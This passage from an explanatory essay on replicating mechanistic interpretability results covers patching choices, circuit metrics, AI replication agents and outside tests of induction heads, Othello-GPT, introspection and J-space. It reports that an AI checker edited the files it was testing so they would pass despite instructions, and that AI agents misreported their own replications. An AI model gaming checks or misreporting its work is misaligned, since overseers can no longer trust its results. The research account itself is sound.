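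She also has to choose how to corrupt the sentence. Some researchers swap the name, while others add random noise to the numbers that represent it. Zhang and Nanda found that the two methods pick out different heads. With noise, one early head seemed to make the model worse at the task, although earlier evidence suggested that it helps. They suspect that noise puts the network into a state it never reaches in normal use, much as setting a neuron to zero can. When they studied how a larger GPT-2 recalls facts, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped names.

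How large a patch's effect looks also depends on the unit of measurement and on where the model started. If the two names were the only options, raising the logit difference from 0 to 4 would lift the probability of "Mary" from 50% to 98%, but raising it from 4 to 8 would add less than two points. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore recommends using several measures, at least one of them close to linear in logits.

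Notebooks add another hazard because readers can run the cells in any order. The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* reminds readers to clear each patch after use. If they forget, the old patch stays active in the next experiment, and they may get a result that nobody can reproduce after restarting the notebook.

### What happened to the 87%

Patching can also test a whole circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* kept its circuit running and replaced the activations outside it with averages from similar sentences about three different people. The circuit alone preserved 87% of the model's usual logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the test with small changes to the method.

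| Choice | Original test | Alternative | Score under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to replace | Whole components | Individual connections between components | Much higher |
| Replacement value | Average over other prompts | Activation from a single other prompt | Lower |
| Position in the sentence | Only the positions the circuit specifies | Every position alike | Lower |
| Prompts behind the average | About seven per sentence template | More | Higher |
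| Order of calculation | Average the logit differences, then take a percentage | Take a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The last row, whether to average before or after dividing, can change the score substantially, but it looks minor enough that people leave it out of a paper. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% if we average first. If we divide first, it scores 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. When the full model barely prefers either name, the denominator is close to zero and the percentage becomes very large. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

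They worried most about the version that replaces individual connections at specific positions, because it best matches the original paper's claims about the circuit. Its median score was well over 100%, so the circuit alone gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the whole model did.

None of this makes the 87% figure a mistake, since some of the alternatives test a different claim. Replacing activations with their averages preserves what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Replacing them with zeros would destroy that information too, so the circuit would also have to include the parts of the model that compute it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices, so comparing their percentages without the code is close to meaningless.

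### Shared tools and shared mistakes

Collins's laser builders needed visits and phone calls to get a machine working, but an interpretability student can now download most of what she needs. TransformerLens loads more than 40 open models, and its creator wanted researchers to get from an idea to a result as quickly as possible. In ARENA, a training course, newcomers work out for themselves how a small model does tasks such as checking whether brackets balance. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope supplies ready-made sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma models, so outsiders don't have to train their own. Anthropic researchers and a colleague in Amsterdam released *circuit-tracer*, a library that traces which features led to a given output and joins them into a graph. Earlier tools for this were complicated and scattered over several libraries (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025).

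Shared code makes checking easier, but it also makes the checks less independent. If a popular library miscounted positions whenever it added the marker at the start of a prompt, ten teams with ten different models might report heads that attend to the previous word when the heads were attending to the word before that. Even if the teams had written their own code on top of the library and never spoken to each other, their agreement would provide about as much evidence as one result.

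Something similar happened with a shared answer key. Researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on tiny transformers built from known programs, whose correct circuits they could look up, and none of the methods fully recovered them. Miller and colleagues noticed that the key listed the connections a circuit needs when activations are replaced with zeros, whereas the methods replaced them with activations from other prompts. One listed connection carried only information about word positions, which is the same for every prompt, so replacing it changed nothing. All three methods found the circuits perfectly when tested against a matching key, with two of them adapted to work on connections.

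The obvious precaution is to repeat the important step in a different library, but the purpose of the second notebook still matters. Penzai's *induction heads* uses separate software to look for induction heads in Gemma 7B, but its stated purpose is to demonstrate the software and generate ideas, not to measure the heads precisely or reproduce earlier results exactly. A reader could learn a lot from it, but it does little to confirm a published number.

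### An AI system that runs the code

Most reviewers don't have time to run a paper's code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads the write-up, runs the code, tries to repeat the results in a fresh session without seeing the report, and checks whether the finding extends to another model or new data. In February 2026, they tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. Ten were published human projects, ten were AI agents' replications of known results, and ten were AI agents' investigations of open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm.

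MechEvalAgent agreed more than 80% of the time with human judges who worked through the same checklists. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 more that they had missed. When Bai and colleagues stopped it from running code, or let it read only the report, agreement fell to about 45% on average. The human judges spent over three hours on a typical human-written project, while MechEvalAgent usually took about one hour.

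Missing packages, trouble loading models and arrays of the wrong shape caused many of the execution failures. Shape errors are common in code that handles individual attention heads. Some human projects had simpler problems. One lacked the code for the probing and attack experiments that its paper reported, and another included a notebook that wouldn't open because of an unclosed bracket.

The most instructive failure involved an AI agent's replication of a known result, a circuit that completes acronyms. The agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's outputs and the model's. Its code used only the first 20 examples, but its report didn't mention this, so readers couldn't have known what the 0.66 measured. The human judges missed it too. MechEvalAgent followed the instructions, used all the examples, and got 0.72. Neither number comes from the human paper that discovered the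 circuit, so the discrepancy doesn't count against that paper.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but this figure isn't comparable to the one from psychology. The checklist counts repeated blocks of code as failures, and AI agents' notebooks often contain errors that the agents fixed a few lines later. A project also failed a check if MechEvalAgent marked it as failed in any of three runs.

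These good results also call for caution. The human judges were three of the paper's own authors, with only one assigned to each project. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was supposed to be testing so that they would pass, despite instructions not to, and the researchers had to restrict its access. I would still rather have such a checker than none, but someone has to check its work.

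### Testing a claim without the paper

A new experiment might reveal a flaw in the original design that rerunning the code can't. In *Mechanist* (August 2026), Wang, Fang and colleagues gave AI systems only the central claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers. The task was replication rather than reproduction, because each system had to design its own experiment, run it and interpret the result without access to the paper or its code. Three human experts rated the work. Mechanist, the researchers' own system, scored 87% for its use of data, 83% for experimental design, 92% for execution and 87% for analysis. It beat Claude Code, a general coding agent, by roughly 9 to 13 points on each measure.

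These scores measure how well Mechanist ran its experiments, not what share of the 16 claims turned out to be true. A careful experiment that contradicted a paper could have scored well if it came with a plausible explanation for the difference. The comparison with Claude Code also shows how a replication can depart from the claim it is meant to test. One claim called for a particular steering method, and Claude Code used another. If the experiment had failed, it would have been hard to tell whether the claim was false or the different method had caused the failure.

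Hiding a paper from an AI system doesn't remove what the underlying model learned about it in training. In a March 2026 study, Haklay and colleagues built a system around Claude Opus 4.1, gave it the components of six published circuits, and had it work out what each component did. Its explanations matched the human ones fairly well. But when they asked Claude about the "Mary and John" circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the attention heads by number and said what each one did.

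The system's work didn't reveal this, because it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's vocabulary, and got some of the answers wrong. On another task, Claude showed no sign of remembering the paper but guessed something close to the published mechanism, since a model has only so many plausible ways to keep track of which object is in which box.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether the system was using its experiments at all by mixing the real results with shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed until the shuffled share passed about 70%, then fell sharply, so memory alone can't explain the performance. Below 70%, the system may have been remembering the answer or finding the pattern through the noise, and the test can't distinguish between them.

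In MechEvalAgent's trials, an AI agent replicating the same circuit found that its version preserved −4.2% of the model's logit difference, which means that the replicated circuit slightly favored the wrong name. The agent still concluded that the evidence strongly supported the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was repeating what it had learned in training.

The published answers aren't always right either. One head in a small model called Pythia-160M was labeled a "previous-token head", but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 passages, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. A system that reproduced the label would still have earned a point. Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer, in which they swap the weights of two heads that supposedly do the same job and check whether the model's output changes. The published groupings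 of heads did much better on this test than random groupings in all five tasks they tried.

### When outsiders don't have the model

Suppose a company reports the refusal result for a private model. Outsiders can check the 95 refusals by sending the hundred prompts through the public service, provided the company still offers the same version. They can't check the 10 refusals after the direction is removed, because removing it requires access to the activations. Patching, ablation and training a sparse autoencoder require the same access. Anthropic's release of circuit-tracer lets outsiders use the method on open-weight models, but they would need Claude's weights to check a graph of Claude's computation.

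Researchers usually turn to a substitute, as in Mechanist's study of belief. If a model learns that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, it may give Los Angeles as the real location, or give the real location when asked what James thinks. Wang and colleagues report these mistakes in GPT, Gemini and Claude as well as in open models. They looked for the cause in Pythia and OLMo, whose developers released weights from many stages of training. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, switching off one attention head cut accuracy on questions about what James thinks from 0.86 to 0.34, while switching off random heads made little difference. They found similar heads in OLMo.

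That is decent evidence about Pythia and OLMo. It also gives Anthropic's researchers something specific to look for in Claude, but Claude could make the same mistake for a different reason. When a company reports a mechanism and outsiders can't find it in an open model, the result is as ambiguous as any other failed replication on a new model. Even if they did find it, that wouldn't reveal an error in the company's own calculation, such as counting evasive replies as compliance.

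A company could release more without giving away its model, including the prompts, the replies, the recorded activations and the analysis code. Outsiders could then count the refusals again and train their own probes. Like the psychology teams that started from the final dataset, they could check the calculations but not how the company had produced the data. To see what happens inside the model on a new prompt, they would still need the company to run the experiment or give them access to the model.

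## Independent replication: what held up and what changed

Researchers need to replicate a result, not just rerun its notebook, to show that the claim holds beyond the original code. Other researchers have now tried to replicate most of interpretability's best-known claims, at least in part. Outright failures are less common than partial successes, in which the effect reappears but is weaker, appears only in some models, or turns out to have a different explanation.

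Much of the evidence on older claims comes from papers about other questions. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks when a mechanism found in one model should appear in another. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) test whether circuits that look different also work differently. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) revisit three papers on how models choose between memorised facts and information in the prompt in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a report by researchers at several organisations, covers *attribution graphs*, which are diagrams of the features that led to a given output. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, contributed to several of the replications.

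In the table, "reinterpreted" means that the result came out again but a different explanation fits it better.

| Claim | Original finding | Who repeated it, and on which models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Anthropic, 2022: transformers contain heads that continue repeated text, and these may do most of the learning from a prompt | Redwood, Tom Lieberum and several later groups, on models of many sizes | Held for the heads; still disputed for their role |
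| Features from sparse autoencoders | Bricken and colleagues, 2023: readable features in a one-layer model | Hoagy Cunningham's team on small Pythia models; Nanda on another one-layer model | Held |
| The board in Othello-GPT | Kenneth Li's team, 2022: a network trained only on lists of moves represents the board, in a complicated form | Nanda and two colleagues, on the same network | Reinterpreted |
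| The "Mary and John" circuit | 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small pick out the right name | Curt Tigges's team on Pythia models; others on new inputs | Held in narrower form |
| Attribution graphs | Anthropic, 2025: graphs show the steps behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers | Anthropic and outside researchers, on open-weight models | Held in narrower form |
| Heads that favour facts | Three papers: certain heads help a model resist a false statement in its prompt | Campregher and colleagues | Reinterpreted |
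| Introspection | Anthropic, 2025: Claude sometimes notices and names a concept planted in its activations | Several outside groups, on open-weight models | Held in narrower form; not reproduced by the strictest test |
| J-space | Anthropic, 2026: Claude keeps unspoken words in a small shared workspace | Nanda and several others, on open-weight models | Held in narrower form |

### Heads, features and circuits

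Outside researchers have confirmed that induction heads exist, but they still disagree about whether these heads account for most of a model's learning from its prompt. Trott cites two papers from 2025 in the debate over how directly the heads contribute.

Sparse autoencoders had unusually strong early support because two teams, Cunningham's and Bricken's, reported similar results within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. Nanda then trained his own autoencoder and released it with the code. He found many readable features, but also a large group that almost never fired, pointed in nearly the same direction, and had no purpose he could identify. Researchers need comparisons with random networks to tell whether readable features show that a network has learned anything.

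The circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary has carried over to other models fairly well. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that Tigges's team tracked it through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the algorithm stayed stable even when the heads carrying it out changed. But other researchers found that the GPT-2 circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs, and its average score doesn't reveal these failures.

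Attribution graphs are harder to judge. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they seemed to show multi-step reasoning, rhymes planned in advance and concepts shared between languages, but outsiders can't repeat that work because they don't have the model. In a later joint report, Anthropic and its collaborators traced multi-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, so the method isn't limited to Claude. But Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, the first two names on the report, also led Anthropic's original work, so the report is better described as a collaboration than as an independent test.

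### Othello-GPT and the wrong question

Li's team trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and it learned to propose legal moves. The training data didn't include the board itself, so the researchers wanted to know whether the model kept track of the board anyway.

They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, got more than a fifth of the squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer got fewer than 2% wrong. The team then altered the activations until the better probe's output matched a different board, and the network began predicting moves that were legal on that board. This was good evidence that the network used its record of the board. The linear probes' high error rate was odd, though, because researchers had found that many other features were simple directions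 in the activations.

In 2023 Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg asked a different question about the same network. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, so tracking which side is black would be of little use. It might instead record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, for example by storing +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs".

| Player to move | Colour of the disc | Stored number |
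|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 |
| White | White | +1 |

A black disc is stored as +1 on half the turns and −1 on the other half. No weighted sum of that number and the turn can separate black from white, but a probe with an extra layer can combine the two to compute the colour. Linear probes that Nanda's team trained to detect "mine" and "theirs" classified nearly every square correctly. The team could also change the network's moves by shifting its activations along the directions they had found.

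Replication strengthened the main claim, that the network represents the board and uses that representation. The representation had seemed complicated only because of what Li's team asked about. They had asked about colour because that is how people describe an Othello board. A failed linear probe shows only that the network doesn't store a property in the form the researcher asked about.

This wasn't quite a replication by strangers. Nanda's team used the original weights, and Wattenberg was an author of both papers.

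### Different circuits, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues show that if two teams look for the circuit behind the same behaviour and find different lists of connections, it doesn't follow that one team is wrong or that the model has two mechanisms.

The researchers chose a simple task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must continue with D. They sorted the vocabulary into four bands, from common to rare, and added a mixed set for comparison. A standard program then searched for the circuit by removing connections one at a time and keeping those whose removal hurt the model's performance most. They ran three searches for each combination of five Pythia models and five word sets, which produced 75 circuits.

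The model seemed to use much the same mechanism for rare and common words, although the circuits for rare words were larger and used different connections. When the researchers ran each circuit on the other frequency bands, the connections that had looked specialised helped there too, and a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Copying activations from a run on one band into a run on another also worked, so the internal representations were interchangeable.

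Even repeated searches on the same band produced different circuits, probably because the network contains spare routes. If either of two connections can carry a signal, removing one does no harm while the other remains. The program removes whichever it happens to test first and then has to keep the other. A small change in the words can reverse which one it keeps.

A replication that finds different connections doesn't by itself refute the original. The second team would have to run both circuits on the same inputs, keeping only the connections listed for each, and check whether one can replace the other. Many earlier studies kept every outgoing connection from each selected component. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this greatly inflates a circuit's apparent accuracy and hides the differences between circuits.

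### Stored facts against the prompt

If a prompt reads "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in", a language model can repeat "Rome" or use what it learned in training. Three earlier papers had examined the attention heads involved, but their accounts didn't fully agree. Campregher and colleagues tried to reproduce and reconcile the three papers' findings in a study published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

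The main disagreement was over what the fact-promoting heads do. They might detect that "Rome" is false and suppress it. Or they might suppress any word the model is about to copy from its prompt, true or false, so that "Paris" wins only because "Rome" was the word available for copying. Both accounts predict the same result for the sentence about Rome, but their predictions differ when the prompt is true. If it reads "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", a head that detects falsehoods should not suppress "Paris", while a head that suppresses copying should make "Paris" less likely.

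Campregher and colleagues found that strengthening the heads can also inhibit correct facts, which supports the copying account. The heads still behave as the earlier work observed, but "promotes facts" describes that behaviour poorly. The pattern also varied with subject matter, and the heads in larger models were more specialised by category, so a result from prompts about cities may not hold for prompts about companies.

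### How much introspection counts as introspection?

Whether researchers conclude that a model can introspect, or report on its own internal states, can depend heavily on how they define success. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Lindsey found a direction in Claude's activations that represented a concept. He then added it to the activations at a chosen layer while Claude read a question asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

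To pass the strict test, Claude had to say yes, name the right concept, do so promptly and remain coherent. Promptness matters because a model that has already started writing about the concept could infer the answer from its own words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed in about 20% of trials. Other versions of Claude did worse, and models trained only to predict text showed no sign of the ability.

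In 2026 Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the experiment on large open-weight models. The models could detect that something was unusual but couldn't reliably identify the concept.

An independent researcher then tried the strict test on Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models. He injected two of Lindsey's concepts, love and writing in capitals, at five strengths. None of the 400 trials passed, and the model never falsely reported a thought in 80 trials without an injection. At low strengths it wrote sensibly but didn't mention the concept, while at high strengths it named the concept but wrote nonsense. Lindsey had found a range in between where Claude named the concept and still wrote sensibly, but a finer search on Llama found no such range.

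A less strict test gave a more favourable result. Working with colleagues, a researcher who publishes as vgel measured how an injection shifted the scores of possible answers, instead of looking at the model's final answer. Given suitable context, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B showed a signal that peaked around layers 60 to 62 and fell sharply before the output.

| What counts as success | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Open-weight models |
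|---|---|---|
| An internal signal that something was injected | Other evidence suggests more than Claude reports | Yes, in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
| Saying that something is unusual | Yes, in some trials | Yes, in Lederman and Mahowald's models |
| Saying so, naming the concept promptly and staying coherent | About 20% of trials at the best setting | None of 400 trials on Llama 3.1 405B |

The softer test also has a weakness, because injecting a strong signal might make a model more inclined to say yes to any question. Another researcher, Godet, raised this concern about small models in 2025. A fair version of the test would include unrelated questions to which the right answer is no.

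The Llama result shows that being large isn't enough for a chatbot to introspect by the strict standard. The researcher suspects that Anthropic's later training gives Claude the ability, but he tested only two concepts, used different injection software, and ran a compressed version of Llama because he couldn't afford the hardware for the full one. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the comparison on Claude that would settle the question.

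### What outsiders made of J-space

On 6 July 2026 Anthropic published *A global workspace in language models*. The title refers to a theory of human consciousness in which the brain has a small shared workspace. The contents of this workspace are available for speech, reasoning and deliberate control, while most processing happens outside it. Anthropic reported that Claude has something that works similarly and named it J-space. People outside Anthropic have tested the findings quite thoroughly for work so recent.

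The method extends an older technique, the *logit lens*, which takes the activations from a middle layer and converts them into words as if they came from the last layer. It works poorly at early layers, which may represent things differently. The *J-lens* first estimates how a small change at the middle layer would affect the last one. If *h*ₗ stands for the activations at layer *l* and *h*_L for those at the last layer, it calculates

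J = average of ∂*h*_L / ∂*h*ₗ

over many texts, positions and later positions. It then multiplies the activations by J before converting them into words. The top words are roughly those the model is disposed to say, now or soon, and each word in the vocabulary has a direction of its own. J-space consists of the activations that a small number of these directions can make up, usually no more than 25.

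*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes what happens when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs an animal that spins webs has. The model's J-space contains "spider", although the word appears nowhere in the text. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. In a larger test, swaps such as France for China, meant to redirect questions about capitals, languages and continents, produced the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials.

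Anthropic gave Nanda an advance draft and published his replication alongside remarks by neuroscientists and philosophers in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Nanda and two junior researchers used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They found a weak but positive effect when they swapped concepts the model was about to report. They had moderate success getting it to hold a concept in mind on request, and clear success with concepts in several languages. Their experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, and Nanda thought this might be because his team made mistakes or because the model was less capable.

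The most instructive part of Nanda's replication is his test of two-step questions. "The capital of the country that makes champagne" should lead the model from France to Paris. If the model does go through France, replacing France in the middle layers should work better than replacing Paris, because the model hasn't reached Paris yet. That is what happened in Claude. In Qwen, replacing France worked a little, and Nanda would have reported a modest success if he hadn't also tried replacing Paris, which always worked better. The directions for France and Paris may be related, so that changing one partly changes the other. Nanda's own guess was that his questions were too easy.

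In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) reran eleven kinds of experiment on the same Qwen model. Some of their numbers are very close to Anthropic's.

| Test | Original study | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping a concept changes what the model reports | 59–88% | 69% |
| Swapping the hidden step changes the answer to a two-step question | 54–70% | 52% |
| Swapping one concept redirects different kinds of question | 40% | 42% |
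| The model reports a concept it wasn't already using | Most of 100 concepts | No |
| Number of words held at once | About 25 | 0.7 |
| Concepts that survive a second task | Concepts survive | 6 of 21 |

The 52% success rate doesn't resolve Nanda's concern, because it can't show whether the model went through the hidden step. The injected-concept row is consistent with the null result on Llama. Wang and Reid did find one model that could report such concepts, the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro. It gave the injected word as its top answer 31% of the time. Ouro runs through its layers four times, and its developers trained it to produce a readable answer after every pass. Wang and Reid think this training matters more than model size. That is plausible, but they compared only three models, which differ in many other ways.

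Outsiders disagree most about selectivity. When Anthropic's researchers swapped Spanish for French in Claude's J-space, Claude named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language but continued the passage in good Spanish. *JLence*, one person's project on a laptop, reproduced five of six headline findings, all but selectivity, on Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the largest of these models, the same swap also turned the continuation into French. Wang and Reid, using a model with 27 billion parameters, did find a large gap between explicit questions and automatic writing. Model size may explain the different results, as the *JLence* write-up suggests, but the two projects also used different methods.

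*JLence* also included a useful control, in which swapping France for China shouldn't affect the answer to a question about Germany. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the answer stayed Berlin, but in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model it became Beijing. The direction that seemed to represent "France" apparently represented something closer to "European country". The strength of the swap may be part of the problem, since Neuronpedia, which now offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 open models, warns that it is easy to apply too strong an intervention to small models.

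The most negative report, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, comes from a self-described beginner. The J-lens lost to the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. The work is careful, but most of it measures how well each lens recovers the model's next word, and the J-lens is mainly meant to find words the model isn't about to say. The J-lens also did worse at predicting later words, which is stronger evidence against it. However, the logit lens is hard to beat on GPT-2, and *JLence* also found it ahead in the smallest model tested but behind the J-lens in larger ones.

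The GPT-2 project also showed how a score can mislead. Keeping only the largest 1% of the numbers in J made the J-lens win at 7 of 11 layers. But when the author checked the modified lens's top guesses across 60 prompts, there were only nine different ones, all fillers such as commas and spaces, which score well because they are common.

*MicroLens* (2026) reports that J-lens swaps work for facts in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, but succeed at most 7% of the time for antonyms and translations. Pasting in all of the new word's activations succeeds 80–88% of the time, so the information is there but the lens doesn't capture it. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) examined nine models that handle both images and text and found that the final word becomes easier to read within the layers that look like a workspace. This is suggestive, but the study only observed what the layers contain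 and didn't test what they do.

The basic finding has held up well. The middle layers of several open models contain readable, unspoken words, and swapping them often changes the answer. The claims that make J-space resemble a workspace in a brain have less support, especially those about its capacity and its separation from automatic processing. The evidence is also fairly independent. Anthropic invited Nanda but not the others, and Wang and Reid used the original fitting code, but *JLence* uses code written from scratch. It helped that replication took few resources. Nanda's team fitted its lens with 25 short texts, and says a coding agent did most of the job well from the paper alone.

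### When to expect the same mechanism in another model

When researchers fail to find a mechanism in a new model, the result is ambiguous unless they had good reason to expect it there. Biologists have some idea which findings should carry over from one mouse to another, but Trott argues that interpretability has no comparable theory. A model depends on its architecture, its random starting values and its training data, and researchers seldom say which other models their claim is meant to cover.

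Trott also points out that "the same circuit" can mean several things, and proposes five. Induction heads are his most promising example.

| What the models might share | What that would mean | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Components do the same job | Yes, in models of various sizes |
| Development | They appear at a similar point in training | Yes |
| Position | They sit at a similar depth | Usually, relative to the model's size |
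| Relations | They work with the same kinds of partner | Yes, by definition, with a head that looks one word back |
| Configuration | They occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights | Trott cites no evidence |

Trott tested the idea on attention heads that attend to the previous word. Pythia's developers trained nine versions of each model that differ only in their random seed, and Trott measured these heads at 16 points in training for four sizes of model. In every size, the heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion words and word fragments. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. In larger models, the heads appeared earlier, developed faster and attended more strongly to the previous word.

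The locations of the heads varied much more. Someone who found such a head in one version of the model and checked the same position in another might find nothing and wrongly report a failed replication.

Trott measured where the heads attend, which, as he acknowledges, doesn't establish what they do with that information. His models also come from one family and share their training data, so the results are weak evidence about Claude or Gemini. But he sensibly suggests that simple operations that help predict text will be common, because any model trained to predict text is likely to learn them. Attending to the previous word is a good example. Keeping intermediate results where many parts of a network can use them may be another, which would explain why the basic J-space finding held up in other models. Reporting an injected thought barely helps a model predict text, so we should expect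 large differences between models in this ability.

### Second Look Research

Most of these replications happened because somebody was curious. Zephaniah Roe, a college student, thought AI safety needed people who would replicate papers routinely. He complained on the forum LessWrong that he and his colleagues were struggling to replicate several well-received papers. He said one popular paper was mostly false and got its attractive statistics from a very specific evaluation. He estimated that a junior researcher could check a typical paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could check most of the important ones for about $200,000 a year.

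Several readers offered money, but a team that had followed up one paper on training models with human feedback said the job took far longer than Roe's estimate. Another reader objected that Roe hadn't named a single paper. Roe replied that it would be unfair to name one without a proper write-up, and admitted that he hadn't emailed the researchers whose paper he criticised.

Nanda supported the idea but warned against confusing fragile results with misleading or false ones. Fragile results are real but depend on tacit knowledge and details that are easy to get wrong. A newcomer whose replication fails may not be able to tell which kind of result he tried to replicate. Collins's laser builders had the same difficulty, although they at least knew that a laser was possible. Roe accepted the warning but answered that a fragile result becomes misleading if its authors present it as general. He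 seems right, because a paper claims too much if it reports a real effect without saying that the effect needs one particular layer, prompt and strength.

Roe's proposal grew into Second Look Research, which ran a fellowship for replications in the summer of 2026. Its fellows ran into many of the problems already seen in released notebooks, including incomplete code and settings that differed from those in the paper. Writing up a result could take longer than the engineering. Many of the most interesting findings came from repeating old experiments on new models. For example, Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning produced broadly the same results with GPT-5.5, a much more capable model than those Google had tested. The organisation now plans to have an undergraduate rerun selected experiments whenever an important model comes out, at a cost of up to $5,000 each.

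Little of this work was interpretability in the sense of looking inside a network. Most of the examples Second Look Research has described test what models do or write. One tests whether models can use meaningless filler text to do extra reasoning. The closest to interpretability is a test of how well models control their own internal states. Behavioural experiments suit Second Look's plan because researchers can run them on a new commercial model the day it appears, without access to its weights.

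Newer models may have been trained on descriptions of famous behavioural experiments, and some now respond with suspicion to the scenario from a well-known study of models that fake good behaviour. Rerunning that study on a new model therefore partly tests whether the model recognises it. Older interpretability results avoid this problem. GPT-2's weights haven't changed since 2019, so a researcher who doubts a claim about its circuits can still examine the same network that the original study used.

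## Controls: random networks and simpler methods

A result can hold up in every replication and still be wrong, because the test might have come out the same way whether or not the claim was true. Researchers guard against this with a *control*, a comparison in which the claimed effect should be absent or weaker. The two most useful controls in interpretability are a network that has learned nothing and a simpler method applied to the same task.

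### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found apparent responses in its brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) retells the story as a warning to interpretability researchers.

The mistake was failing to correct for the number of comparisons. Scanner software divides a brain into small cubes, called voxels, and tests each one. Suppose there are 8,000 voxels, and a voxel counts as active if chance alone would produce such a strong signal only once in 1,000 tests. A brain with no activity should then yield 8,000 × 0.001 = 8 active voxels. If the tests are independent, the probability of finding none is 0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold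 by the number of tests. Keeping the risk of even one false positive below 5% then requires a threshold of 0.05/8,000 for each voxel, or about 6 in a million.

A second laboratory that scanned another salmon would probably find active voxels too, and might report a successful replication. But the voxels would be in different places, so anyone who checked the original locations would discover the mistake.

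Replication doesn't catch every false result in interpretability. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT with random parameters. Some activations correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a correction for multiple comparisons would probably remove those correlations. But a probe trained on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance. This wasn't a fluke, because a random network still produces different activations for "dreadful" and "delightful", and a probe can learn which activations go with bad reviews. Other teams could repeat the experiment with new code and new reviews and find the same effect, but they would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned about sentiment. To test whether a trained network has learned about sentiment, they would have to compare its probe results with those from a random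 network, rather than with chance.

### Saliency maps

People who study image networks had made that comparison years earlier. Their saliency maps, which highlight the influential pixels, can look very convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a map can help debug a network only if it depends on the network's parameters, since these hold everything the network has learned. In their simplest example, a network computes *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and the map consists of *w*₁ and *w*₂, so changing the weights changes the map.

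"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested saliency maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, either all at once, cumulatively from one layer to the next, or in one layer at a time. Each new map was compared with the original. If the map for a photograph of a bird still looks like a bird after all the weights have been randomized, it mostly reflects the photograph rather than what the network learned.

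Plain gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would affect the network's answer, passed. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that keeps only the positive signals and produces much crisper pictures, failed. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) gives two more examples of failure. With layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's answer among the pixels, a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. Multiplying each gradient by its pixel's value left the outline of a handwritten 3, which is less surprising because the multiplication puts the picture into the map.

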